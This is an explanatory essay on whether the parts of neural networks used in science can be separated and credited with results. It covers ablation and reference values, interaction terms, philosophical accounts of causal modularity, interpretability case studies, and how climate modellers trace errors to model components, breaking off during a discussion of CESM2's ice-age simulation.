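# Modularity and separable components in neural networks used for scientific explanation

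## Neural network components and what it means to switch one off

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the function's outputs match a large set of examples. Scientists use such networks to forecast the weather, model the responses of brain areas and fit laws to measurements. Some also want to attribute a result to one part of the network, much as a climate modeller can trace a bias to the part of a climate model that handles clouds. They can do this only if the network has some modularity, meaning that one can change or remove a part without altering how the others work. Modularity in this sense comes in degrees, and *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) refers to subsystems that are "relatively independent".

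### A network as a composed function

The simplest design, a feedforward network, is a chain of functions in which each takes the previous one's output as its input:

f(x) = fₙ(… f₂(f₁(x)) …)

Here x is a list of numbers, each function in the chain is a layer, and n is the depth of the network. The textbook section *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks* explains that a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (relu), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without the nonlinear step, extra layers would be redundant, because a linear function of a linear function is also linear. Each number that a layer outputs is the activation of one neuron, or unit, and it changes with the input, unlike the weights, which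 are fixed after training.

The same textbook works through a network small enough to read. It has three inputs, x, y and z, each 0 or 1, and should output y if x is 1 and z if x is 0. One can write a solution by hand with a middle layer of two neurons:

h₁ = relu(x + y − 1)

h₂ = relu(−x + z)

Neuron h₁ is active only when x and y are both 1, h₂ only when x is 0 and z is 1, and the last layer gives an output near 1 if either is active. Training on examples of the same task led to this instead:

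h₁ = relu(2.47x + 0.00002y − 2.74z + 2.74)

h₂ = relu(3.62x + 4.01y + 0.23z − 3.84)

output = sigmoid(−4.42h₁ + 6.64h₂ + 4.95)

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The trained network comes within about 1 per cent of the right answer on all eight inputs. But h₁ no longer has a simple description, and another training run can give quite different weights.

GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022, *GraphCast*), has the same ingredients on a far larger scale. It takes the state of the global atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead, which can be fed back in as input until the forecast reaches ten days. Each state has 227 variables, including temperature, wind and humidity at various heights, at each of 1,038,240 grid points. An encoder maps these onto a coarser mesh of 40,962 points around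 the globe, sixteen further layers pass information between mesh points, and a decoder maps the result back onto the grid. In the middle layers, each mesh point has a list of 512 numbers, and MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, treat each position in the list as a neuron.

A component is any part of a model that a researcher picks out to study. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) sorts the candidates into weights, neurons, subnetworks (groups of connected neurons) and the patterns of activity in a layer. A researcher can also pick a subspace, a set of directions in a layer's activity, each of which may draw on many neurons. The choice limits what the researcher can find. When MacMillan and Ouellette looked for the part of GraphCast that tracks tropical cyclones, the best single neuron scored 0.01 on a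 detection measure where 1 is perfect, which is no better than guessing. A weighted combination of neurons scored 0.48, so anyone who had checked only single neurons would have concluded that GraphCast has no part for cyclones.

### Ablation and the reference value

To switch a component off, a researcher runs the network as usual, overwrites the component's output with some other number, and lets the later layers carry on from there. This is ablation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the importance of a component A as

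Δ = (error of the network with A ablated) − (error of the intact network).

The number that replaces a switched-off component's activation is the reference value. One is needed because the later layers still require an input. Zero is the simplest choice. Another is the component's average activation over many inputs. A third, resampling, uses the component's activation on another, randomly chosen input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) favours resampling because the values it puts in all occur naturally, whereas zero is often unlike anything the network met in training.

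The choice of replacement value can change the result a great deal, as the small trained network above shows. When h₁ is set to zero, the output is close to 1 for all eight inputs, so four answers are wrong. Only two are wrong when h₁ is set to its average, about 2.6. Without intervention, h₁ is at or near zero only when x is 0 and z is 1. For any other input, setting it to zero therefore gives the last layer false information, that x is 0 and z is 1, rather than just withholding information.

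Li and Janson call this second kind of damage spoofing, and the plain loss of information deletion. To minimise spoofing, they search for the constant that gives the ablated network the lowest error. A constant carries no information about the input, so if another uninformative value does more harm, the extra harm must be spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences that the model has to complete with the right person's name. For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1 per cent of the damage that zero did, and 33.0 per cent of the damage that the average did. Most of the damage measured by the cruder methods therefore had little to do with what the component contributes. The ranking of zero and the average also varies between networks. In the image classifiers of *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), zero did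 significantly less damage than the average. An ablation result is therefore hard to interpret without its reference value.

### Two branches and their interaction

Suppose the reference value is beyond dispute. There is still a difficulty, and a formula with two parts is enough to show it. Let a network have two branches with outputs a and b, and let its final output be

f = 2a + 3b + c·ab

for some fixed number c. On the input of interest a = b = 1, and the reference value for both is 0.

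When c = 0, the intact output is 2 + 3 = 5. Setting a to 0 lowers the output by 2, to 3, and setting b to 0 lowers it by 3, to 2. The two reductions sum to the whole output, so one can say without qualification that a supplied 2 and b supplied 3. Additive networks are designed to have this form.

When c = 4, the intact output is 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. Setting a to 0 removes both 2a and 4ab and leaves 3, a drop of 6. Setting b to 0 removes both 3b and 4ab and leaves 2, a drop of 7. The drops sum to 13, which is 4 more than the intact output. The extra 4 is the product term, which needs both branches, so each removal eliminates it and the sum counts it twice. This term is the interaction, the part of an output that depends jointly on two or more components and that we can divide among them only by adding a convention.

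| c | Intact output | Cost of removing a | Cost of removing b | Sum of the two | Cost of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 13 | 9 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

With c = −2, the error is in the opposite direction. Removing a alone does not increase the loss, so a appears unused, but only because b compensates for its absence. When both are removed, the loss is three times that predicted from the single removals.

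Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove the general rule: the effect of removing a set of components equals the sum of the single effects plus a correction for every group of two or more. For c = 4 the rule gives 13 − 4 = 9. (The correction is negative because it takes back a double count, even though the product term itself is positive.)

In real networks, the separate effects of removing components can add up to more or less than their joint effect. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) reports that when parts of an image classifier were removed one at a time, the drops in accuracy summed to 15.6 percentage points, although all the parts together had added only 9.1. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that eleven components of GPT-2 small that compensate for one another had single effects summing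 to 0.67 and a joint effect of 1.30.

When c = 4, the contribution of a depends on whether b is present. Removing a lowers the output by 6 if b is in place and by 2 if b is already gone. Averaging over the two orders of removal gives 4 for a and 5 for b. This average is the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) uses it to rank the neurons of a small game-playing network. The two values sum to the full output of 9 because each branch is given half of the interaction, but nothing in f requires an equal split.

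The size of the interaction also depends on the reference value. If the missing branch is replaced with 0.5 instead, with c still at 4, the effects of removing each branch alone fall to 3 and 3.5, the effect of removing both falls to 5.5, and the surplus falls from 4 to 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a bound of this form, in which the interaction between a component and whatever runs alongside it can be large only if the activations change a lot and the later layers' response to them is curved. Small interventions therefore tend to make a network look more additive than large ones do.

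### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long used a different test of whether two functions are separate. In a double dissociation, damage to part A harms task A and spares task B, while damage to part B does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which patients with lesions in Broca's area have trouble producing speech and patients with lesions in Wernicke's area have trouble understanding it. The reverse pattern matters because a single dissociation might only show that one task is harder and so suffers first from any damage.

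The same test works on networks, with ablation replacing the lesion. Here, the four inputs with x = 1 count as one task and the four with x = 0 as another. In the hand-written network, setting h₁ to zero makes two answers wrong where x = 1 and none where x = 0. Setting h₂ to zero makes two answers wrong where x = 0 and none where x = 1, so the network shows a double dissociation. In the trained network, setting h₂ to zero harms only the cases with x = 1, but setting h₁ to zero makes two answers wrong in each group. The trained network therefore shows no double dissociation, although it does the same job as the hand-written one.

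However, the separation returns when the same network is tested with averages as the reference values. Removing h₁ then harms only the cases with x = 0, and removing h₂ harms only those with x = 1. The margin is narrow, since two of the unharmed answers are 0.45, just on the correct side of one half.

Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that a double dissociation still relies on removing one thing at a time, and that in brains a second lesion sometimes restores what the first disrupted. Failing to find a double dissociation is not conclusive either. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, warn against concluding that a computation is not modular because its neurons are not specialised, since the separation may lie between subspaces that share all their neurons.

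### Removable, independent, meaningful

People who call a component separable may mean that it can be removed, that its contribution doesn't depend on the other components, or that it represents something in the target system, the part of the world the model is used to predict or explain. It's easy to establish one of these claims and then assert another.

A researcher can overwrite any number inside a network, so every component is removable, including both branches in every row of the table. Independence is a much stricter condition, and only the row with c = 0 meets it.

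A term can have a clear meaning without making an independent contribution, and it can contribute independently without having a clear meaning. In Newton's law, the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses. Each mass term stands for a physical quantity, but setting either to zero removes the whole force, so neither has a contribution of its own. In the earlier example with c = 0, we can define p = a + b and q = a − b. Then 2a + 3b equals 2.5p − 0.5q, which is also a sum of independent terms. Removing p lowers the sum by 5, and removing q leaves it unchanged. But if a stands for an effect of temperature and b for an effect of humidity, p and q don't stand for anything in particular.

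In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) define elementwise representationality as every element of a model representing some element of the phenomenon. They illustrate it with Newton's model of two bodies and argue that trained networks generally lack it. In their example of predicting students' mathematics grades, a linear model with one input has a slope of 0.77, which represents how strongly a student's Portuguese grade is associated with the mathematics grade. A three-layer network with all the available inputs reduces the squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but a large weight in it may raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the other weights.

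Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, ablated a direction in the eighth layer of the weather model GraphCast. The direction is active at the same mesh points whatever the weather, yet ablating it raised the error in 48-hour forecasts of a standard pressure-related field by 19 per cent. Many other directions of this kind had less effect, but this one shows that a component can be important to a forecast without corresponding to any recognisable feature of the atmosphere. Gu and Last do give some components physical labels such as "convection", but they base these labels on statistical association and say explicitly that this does not show the component represents the process.

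Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish auditing a model, to learn how it behaves, from scientific inference, to learn about the phenomenon. Ablation is mainly a way to audit. When Gu and Last turned the convection-associated direction down to its normal level in seven rapidly intensifying storms, the forecast storms deepened less, by a median of 2.5 hectopascals of central pressure. That helps explain why GraphCast's storms deepen, but it does not by itself show whether convection deepens real storms. GraphCast also learned from a reconstruction of past weather in which the central pressures of these seven storms are more than 40 hectopascals too high, so even a component that reproduced the training data perfectly would give storms that are far too weak.

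## Modularity in scientific theories and causal explanations

Anyone who credits a forecast to one component of a network is giving a causal explanation, and philosophers have argued for decades about what such explanations require. Some think we can explain a system only if it has separable parts. Others think that many ordinary causal systems lack such parts, or that a theory made of unconnected parts is a poor one.

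### Near-decomposable systems

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave the best-known account of partial separability in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He describes a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, though the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

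Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable, meaning that the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, a room depends on the others only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the building. If we tabulate the rates of heat flow between each pair of cubicles, listing the cubicles room by room, the large numbers all fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some limit ε.

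The investigator chooses how small ε must be, so near-decomposability comes in degrees. Simon admits that very few conceivable tables have this form, but he thinks many natural systems do, because complex systems evolve much faster when they can build on stable intermediate parts. He illustrates the advantage with a safe that has ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief searching blindly would need about fifty billion billion tries on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 500 tries on average.

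Simon also considers the possibility that the world looks hierarchical because we fail to notice or understand whatever isn't, though he thinks the evolutionary explanation is at least half the truth. The same doubt applies to a search for separable parts in a neural network, since it finds only the parts its method can detect.

The building is also a favourable case because heat flow is linear and evens out differences, so a weak link between two rooms never has dramatic consequences. *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that non-linearity is a problem for near-decomposability and that the 1962 paper does not address it. Neural networks are non-linear by design. A feedforward network also has no short run in which its parts could settle before affecting one another, because each layer computes its output once and passes it on.

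### Changing one equation at a time

In the philosophy of causation, modularity usually concerns interventions rather than the strength of interactions. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, defend a principle used in much causal inference. Roughly, once we know a variable's direct causes, learning its value gives us no further information about anything except its own effects. They argue that anyone who holds that we can use causes to manipulate their effects must accept this principle. Their view also includes a modularity condition. A system of equations, one for each effect with its direct causes on the right-hand side, is modular if we can disrupt any one equation, for instance by fixing its effect from outside, while the others continue to hold.

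Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, makes the condition part of what a mechanism is. His example is a block sliding down a slope. Gravity pulls the block along the slope and friction resists, so its acceleration is

a = g sin φ − μg cos φ

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, φ the angle of the slope and μ the coefficient of friction. Greasing the slope changes the friction and leaves the gravitational pull alone. At 30 degrees, with μ = 0.3, the acceleration is 4.9 − 2.5 = 2.4 m/s². If the grease lowers μ to 0.1, it becomes 4.9 − 0.8 = 4.1 m/s². We can work this out without sliding the block again, by combining the new friction with the old pull. This is why Woodward thinks modularity supports explanation. To explain something, in his view, is to be able to say what would have happened if things had been different, and in a modular system we can follow a change in one part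 through to the overall result. If changing one part always changes the rule that another part follows, he takes it as a sign that we have divided the system in the wrong place.

The relationships must also hold under intervention. A falling barometer regularly precedes a storm, but turning the dial by hand does not cause one, so Woodward does not count the barometer as a cause. Similarly, the activity of a component in a weather model could accompany convection without playing a causal role.

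Tilting the slope changes both forces because φ appears in both terms. The condition permits this, since components may share inputs as long as each continues to follow its own rule. Each neuron in a neural network has its own equation, and ablating a neuron overrides its equation without changing the others. At the level of neurons, every feedforward network therefore satisfies the condition, even an untrained one with random weights. The two-branch formula f = 2a + 3b + 4ab also satisfies it. We can set a to 0 without altering the rule for b or the rule for f, yet the contribution of a still depends on b. The condition thus ensures that removing a component has a definite effect, but not that the effects of removing different components add up.

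Modularity is a more demanding condition when the components are larger. Suppose a researcher finds a group of neurons that respond to cyclones and describes it as a cyclone detector. That description is a rule about what the group does, and it may fail if someone ablates a component upstream, even though every neuron in the group still follows its own equation. Only experiments can show whether such a rule holds under interventions elsewhere in the network.

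### The toaster and the placebo

Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, denies that causal systems are modular in general. Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, distinguishes two meanings of the word. It can mean that another system is possible that differs only in the law for one effect. It can also mean that each effect has a cause of its own, which can push it to any value without disturbing the other effects. She argues mainly against the second claim, but sees no general reason to believe the first either.

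Cartwright's example is a toaster. Heat makes a sensor expand until it closes a circuit, and a magnet then pulls a catch that releases a lever. The lever moves the toast rack and also breaks the circuit. The lever causes the rack to move, but a bolt joins the two, so nothing can move the rack independently while the toaster is in working order. Cartwright rejects the idea of preserving modularity by counting the bolt as a cause that acts only on the rack, because the bolt is part of why the toaster obeys these causal laws, not one of the causes within them. She adds that if causation required modularity, nobody could build a bomb that cannot be defused. Nor could anyone build a device so well sealed that reaching one part disturbs them all, unless we say that what happens inside it isn't causation.

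Cartwright also reports Hausman's defence that what we call the cause of something is usually only part of the complete cause, which includes helping factors and the absence of disturbances, and that two effects of the same lever are unlikely to share all of these. She replies that disturbances often break the connection between cause and effect altogether, whereas a separate cause would have to adjust the effect up or down while leaving the connection in place. Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, thank her for exposing gaps in their argument and rebuild it, but say that some of her criticisms do not persuade them. They also dispute her claim that their principle typically fails when a cause has by-products that occur only by chance. They deliberately do not answer many of her other objections to their view of causation and manipulation.

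Woodward has since conceded, in *Mechanistic Explanation* (2013), that many biological systems are not very machine-like, and he treats being machine-like as a matter of degree. For example, an effect may depend on the overall pattern of connections in a network of cells, and hardly at all on how that pattern is realised in detail. There may then be no single part we can attribute the effect to.

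Cartwright seems right that modularity is not universal. This matters more for explaining the target system than for explaining the network's own behaviour, because a researcher can change any number inside a neural network. Suppose a network has learned to predict the toaster, with one neuron that tracks the lever and another that tracks the rack. We could ablate the rack neuron alone and measure what changes, but no possible intervention on a working toaster corresponds to this, so the result would be a fact only about the network.

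Her discussion of placebos applies directly to ablation. Giving patients a medicine also makes them feel cared for, which may help them recover. If the medicine itself has an effect c and everything else about the treatment has an effect A, a comparison with untreated patients measures c + A. Medical researchers normally give the control group a dummy treatment with the same A and subtract its effect, rather than look for a way of giving the drug that makes A zero. In an ablation, A corresponds to spoofing by the reference value. Li and Janson's least harmful constant is meant to keep A small, but it is not guaranteed to make A zero.

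### Decomposition and localisation in networks

Philosophers of biology have described how scientists find the parts of a system that nobody designed. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies their account to neural networks. Decomposition breaks the system into parts or its behaviour into simpler tasks. Localisation matches each task to the part that carries it out. Researchers may then attempt recomposition, building a working model from what they have learned. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, recommend the same approach and think we should study complex trained networks much as biologists study organisms.

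Both papers discuss a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues generated pictures that strongly activated each neuron in the first five convolutional layers, and used them to sort the neurons into families. They then traced the connections of the curve-detecting neurons back to the input, and found that simple edge filters feed into line detectors, which feed into curve detectors. This circuit has about 50,000 parameters, and nobody designed it. To rule out that the neurons were responding to a few familiar curved objects, the team showed them artificial curves, and found that colour and fill made no difference. Finally, they used their account of the circuit to set the weights of a blank network by hand, and the handmade curve detectors responded very much like the trained ones.

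The handmade version is good evidence that the account of curve detection is correct, since a mistaken account would probably have produced a network that behaved differently. It is weaker evidence that the circuit is separable, because it shows that these steps are enough to detect curves, but not whether the same neurons also have other functions or whether the rest of InceptionV1 would work normally without them.

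Millière and Buckner explain in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that a task can be hard to localise because many networks spread a piece of information over many neurons, each of which also carries other information. Disabling a few neurons can then affect activity throughout the network, which makes it difficult to say what those neurons were doing. They also warn against relying on a decoder, a second model trained to read information out of a network's activity, because its success does not show that the network uses that information. Similarly, if someone threw block letters into a pond, a sensitive enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that would not show that the pond uses the word.

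It may also be a mistake to look for a single correct list of parts. Rabiza describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic divided a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 weighted combinations, which they call features. Some responded to DNA sequences and others to Hebrew text or legal language. The researchers chose how many features to look for, and a larger number gave finer distinctions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) observes that many in the field regard this splitting of features as a problem because they assume that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists work without that assumption, studying organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to know.

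We can write the formula 2a + 3b equally well as 2.5p − 0.5q, and we cannot determine from its output which pair of terms is the real one. This supports Williams and colleagues. But if we want to use the network to explain the weather, meteorology gives us a reason to prefer the pair that stands for effects of temperature and humidity.

### The Sun, Jupiter and the Earth's orbit

Physics offers a case in which the parts are as separate as anyone could wish. The Sun accelerates the Earth by about 5.9 × 10⁻³ m/s². Jupiter accelerates it by at most about 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ m/s², if we treat both planets' orbits as circles, which is more than 18,000 times less. In Newton's theory these accelerations simply add:

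acceleration of the Earth = pull of the Sun + pull of Jupiter + pulls of the other bodies

Each body's pull on the Earth depends on its mass and its position relative to the Earth. If we delete Jupiter's term, the Sun's term at that instant does not change. Because the terms do not interact, we can say how much Jupiter contributes without needing a convention for dividing up an interaction.

The Earth's orbit, by contrast, results from accelerations over a long period, and the Sun's pull at each moment depends on where the Earth is, which depends partly on Jupiter's earlier pull. As a rough calculation, suppose Jupiter constantly pulled the Earth directly away from the Sun at its maximum strength. Ignoring everything else, the Earth would be about 4,000 km out of place after two months, which is less than its own radius. But 4,000 km further out, the Sun's pull is weaker by about 3.2 × 10⁻⁷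 m/s², as much as Jupiter's entire pull. By then Jupiter would be affecting the Earth's motion as much by changing the Sun's pull as by pulling on the Earth directly.

A modular law need not give modular outcomes. The Earth would travel in an ellipse if only the Sun acted on it, and would fly off in an almost straight line at 30 kilometres per second if only Jupiter did. Adding these two paths gives nothing like the Earth's real orbit.

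Deleting the term for Jupiter's pull from the Earth's equation is also different from removing Jupiter. Jupiter pulls on the Sun as well, so removing it would change the Sun's motion. With only the term in the Earth's equation deleted, the equations describe a situation that no real change to the solar system would produce.

Simon notes that scientists often simplify a complicated path by giving the rule that leads from each state to the next. For a planet's orbit, the rule separates into parts but the path doesn't, so it makes sense to look for separable terms in the rule. At least one neural network, built to learn the forces between pairs of bodies, has recovered the law of gravitation from observed orbits. In a weather model, the rule corresponds to a single step and the path to the whole forecast. GraphCast takes forty steps to forecast ten days ahead. Even if a component contributed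 purely additively to one step, its contribution to the tenth day would not be additive, because every later step would start from an altered atmosphere.

### Unification and patchwork

Another tradition treats separability as a weakness, holding that a theory is better the more closely its parts are connected. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that science advances understanding by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of reasoning, as physicists do when they use Newton's laws to explain the motion of cannonballs, planets and tides. Ioannis Votsis added that in a unified hypothesis, evidence for one part also supports the others. He called a theory "monstrous" if it is just a conjunction of claims, each with its own evidence. *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (Freeborn, 2026) applies both ideas to the question of what sort of model a neural network learns.

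Modularity and unity conflict less than they seem to. The Sun's pull and Jupiter's pull are separable, since we can delete either and keep the other. They are also unified, since the same law gives both, so evidence for the law from one pull is also evidence about the other. A list of memorised sums is perfectly modular, since we can delete any line without affecting the rest, but no line gives us any reason to believe another. Votsis objects to the lack of such an evidential connection, which a theory with removable parts can still have.

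Philosophers had already disagreed about whether neural networks can meet Kitcher's standard. As Freeborn recounts, Prasetya argued that they cannot, because tracing an output through millions of parameters gives a derivation that applies to essentially one trained network. Erasmus and Brunet answered that an explanation that unifies less is still an explanation, and that the methods for analysing networks apply to many of them. Freeborn thinks both sides were wrong to treat all networks alike. In his view, training usually produces a patchwork of unconnected parts that handle different regions of the input, and produces something unified only under special conditions.

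His argument starts from the fact that large networks can fit almost anything, even memorising random labels, so there are many patchwork solutions for training to find. Training also proceeds by small adjustments, which tend to reach a locally adequate solution first. For example, an image classifier may rely on texture or background when the object's shape is what matters. Once the network gets every training example right, reorganising it cannot reduce the training error further.

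Freeborn also points out that a network of ReLUs computes a surface made of flat pieces, like a geodesic dome, which can fit a sphere closely without capturing its symmetry. This is less persuasive evidence of separate parts than the point about the missing training signal. The flat pieces share weights, so changing one usually changes others, and a researcher could not remove them one by one.

His main case is a network that learned modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number m. Clocks work this way with m = 12, so 10 + 5 gives 3. Power and colleagues (2022) and Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on a random fraction of all possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Each number had its own symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 10 comes just before 11.

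The network soon got nearly all the training pairs right by memorising the answers, but did no better than chance on the others. Long after its accuracy on the training pairs had peaked, its accuracy on the unseen pairs suddenly rose to nearly perfect, a phenomenon researchers call grokking. When Nanda and colleagues examined the network's internal calculations, they found that it had learned to add by combining rotations. On a clock face, 10 is a turn of 300 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 450 degrees, or one full turn plus 90 degrees, so the hand points to 3. The same procedure works for every pair, whereas the memorised solution needed a separate response for each.

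Freeborn attributes the change largely to weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is added to the error during training. The penalty still favours simpler solutions after the training error has almost disappeared, so it can dislodge a memorised solution that already works. Citing Power and colleagues, he says that without weight decay the network never stops memorising. He adds that a simple rule must exist and that the network must be able to represent it. He suspects that giving each number its own symbol also helped, but says that this case does not establish it. For contrast, he cites work by Nikankin and colleagues on language models for which arithmetic was only a small part of the training text. These models relied on a collection of rules of thumb, with some neurons becoming active whenever a number fell within a certain range.

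A double dissociation in a removal experiment is not evidence that a network has captured the structure of its target system. Suppose a network has memorised its sums and stores each group of them in a different set of neurons. Removing any one set would spoil only its own group of sums, producing a perfect double dissociation. In a network that computes every sum with rotations, damage to the shared procedure should affect sums of every kind. The cleaner dissociation would therefore come from the network that captures the structure of addition less well, although real memorising networks may well be messier than this example.

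Freeborn uses modular addition as a model organism because it is unusually clear, and the tendency he describes allows for exceptions. He expects networks with physical symmetries built in to be less prone to patchwork, and he thinks the evidence so far supports this. He also predicts from his argument that making networks larger will not by itself unify them. Modular addition cannot confirm this prediction, because the comparison he describes did not vary network size.

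### Arguments and experiments

Conceptual argument is strongest when it refutes a general inference, because a single counterexample is enough. The toaster is a counterexample to the inference from causation to separate causes, and the Earth's orbit is a counterexample to the inference from additive forces to additive effects. Such arguments cannot establish how a particular trained network is organised. Kästner and Crook regard decomposability as a matter of degree and say that the degree to which a given network decomposes is an empirical question.

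The network's design does not settle this question either, as the network that learned modular addition shows. The same architecture, trained on the same pairs, contained a set of memorised answers at one time and a general procedure at another. Even parts that people have written separately, and whose purpose they know, may not have separate effects when they run together. Philosophers who study climate models call this fuzzy modularity.

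## How climate modellers trace results to model components

Since the 1970s, climate modellers have been tracing particular errors in their models to particular parts. Philosophers disagree about how far they succeed, and some recommend the practice to scientists who work with neural networks.

### How a climate model is assembled

A climate model is built around equations from classical physics that describe how mass and energy move through the air and the oceans. A computer solves them step by step on a grid that covers the globe. Separate modules handle the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice, and code called the coupler passes quantities between them.

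Many important processes are too small for the grid. If a grid box is 200 kilometres across, the model cannot follow a single cloud. Modellers therefore use parameterizations, simplified formulas that estimate the combined effect of a small-scale process on the whole box. Some rest on theory and others on fits to observations. A simple cloud scheme might estimate how much of a box is cloudy from its average relative humidity h:

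cloud fraction = ((h − h₀) / (1 − h₀))² if h is above h₀, and otherwise 0

A box at 97 per cent humidity is 16 per cent cloudy if the threshold h₀ is 0.95, but has no cloud if h₀ is 0.99. Physics does not determine an exact value for h₀, so modellers tune such numbers, meaning they adjust them until the model as a whole matches observations.

The components of a climate model do not correspond one to one with processes in the climate. The coupler, for example, is a component that does not represent a climate process. Clouds respond to warming in ways that strengthen or weaken it, but no single formula in the model represents this cloud feedback, which emerges when the parts run together.

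### Three kinds of understanding

O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish three kinds of understanding scientists can have of a model. Instrumental understanding is knowing how well the model performs, such as its error rate on a test. Statistical understanding is knowing how the model's outputs depend on its inputs, well enough to give a reason for trusting it. Component-level understanding is being able to trace the model's success or failure to one of its parts.

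*Reviewer comments and our responses*, the published reply to the paper's referees, uses a television to illustrate the difference between statistical and component-level understanding. Someone who discovers that patting the television clears the snow from the screen has statistical understanding. A technician who has no idea why patting helps, but knows that the set needs new backlight strips, has component-level understanding.

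Most popular methods for explaining neural networks provide statistical understanding. For example, O'Loughlin and colleagues describe a study of three networks that turn coarse climate data into local detail. In one, the predicted temperature near the ground in North America depended most on the air temperature at four heights. This makes physical sense, but many different networks could show the same dependence, so it does not explain how this one works. O'Loughlin and colleagues still think a reliable statistical relationship can be more valuable than knowing what one component does, because much of a model's behaviour comes from interactions between components.

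All three kinds concern the model, and what they tell us about the climate is less clear. In their reply to the referees, the authors say that they want component-level understanding mainly for diagnosis and repair, and that any realism would be a bonus. The paper, however, says that scientists who achieve it can be more confident that their models capture some truths about the target system. That confidence also requires evidence from outside the model. A modeller who knows which formula causes an error knows what to repair, but has to compare the repaired formula with real clouds to find out whether it describes them.

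### Ocean heat flowing the wrong way

One of the paper's main examples is a 1995 study by Gleckler and colleagues, which *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (O'Loughlin, 2023) describes in more detail. Gleckler's study examined 15 models from the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), in which 31 groups ran their atmospheric models under the same conditions. AMIP prescribed sea surface temperatures from observations, so the models did not simulate ocean currents. But modellers planned to connect the models to ocean models later, and Gleckler's team wanted to know how much heat the currents would then have to carry.

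Modellers could calculate how much heat ocean currents carry from the heat passing through the sea surface. If a region of the sea gains more heat than it loses and its temperature stays steady, currents must carry the surplus away. Real ocean currents generally carry heat from the tropics towards the poles, but in some of the models the calculated transport ran the wrong way in much of the southern hemisphere, northwards towards the equator.

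The team suspected clouds, because an earlier comparison had found that models disagreed considerably about them. They calculated

cloud radiative forcing = net radiation at the top of the atmosphere − net radiation there under clear skies

for the models and for observations. The models differed from the observations and from one another. The forcing was also correlated with the heat entering the sea, as the equations for the energy budget predict. For example, if a model has too little cloud over the southern seas, too much sunlight reaches the water, and the currents would have to carry the surplus north. Finally, the team repeated the calculation with observed cloud effects in place of the modelled ones, keeping the models' own data for the rest. The heat transport in the southern hemisphere now ran towards the pole.

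This resembles an ablation that substitutes observed values, which are far more realistic than zero. But the team substituted them after the models had run, so the simulated winds and humidity never responded to the corrected clouds. The result is good evidence that the error reached the ocean calculation through the effect of clouds on radiation. It is weaker evidence that the cloud formulas were at fault, because even a perfect formula gives the wrong clouds if another part of the model supplies the wrong humidity.

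O'Loughlin and colleagues consider the objection that the study provides only statistical understanding, since it manipulated data. They answer that the study isolated the cloud components as the cause, and that the physical link between clouds and ocean heat is intelligible. That link makes the finding more than a correlation. But the diagnosis is no more specific than clouds, and O'Loughlin acknowledges that the team did not examine how each model represents them.

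### An ice age that was too cold

In a more recent case, modellers traced a result much further into the code. The Community Earth System Model 2 (CESM2) reproduces twentieth-century warming well, but it predicts that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by more than 5°C, whereas its predecessors predicted 4°C or less. CESM2 may match the twentieth century by coincidence, if it overestimates both the warming from greenhouse gases and the cooling from aerosols, the small particles that pollution adds to the air.

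The Last Glacial Maximum, the coldest part of the last ice age about 21,000 years ago, provided an independent test of CESM2. Natural records of past temperatures suggest that the world was 4.4 to 6.8°C colder than before industrialisation, but CESM2 simulated a world more than 11°C colder.

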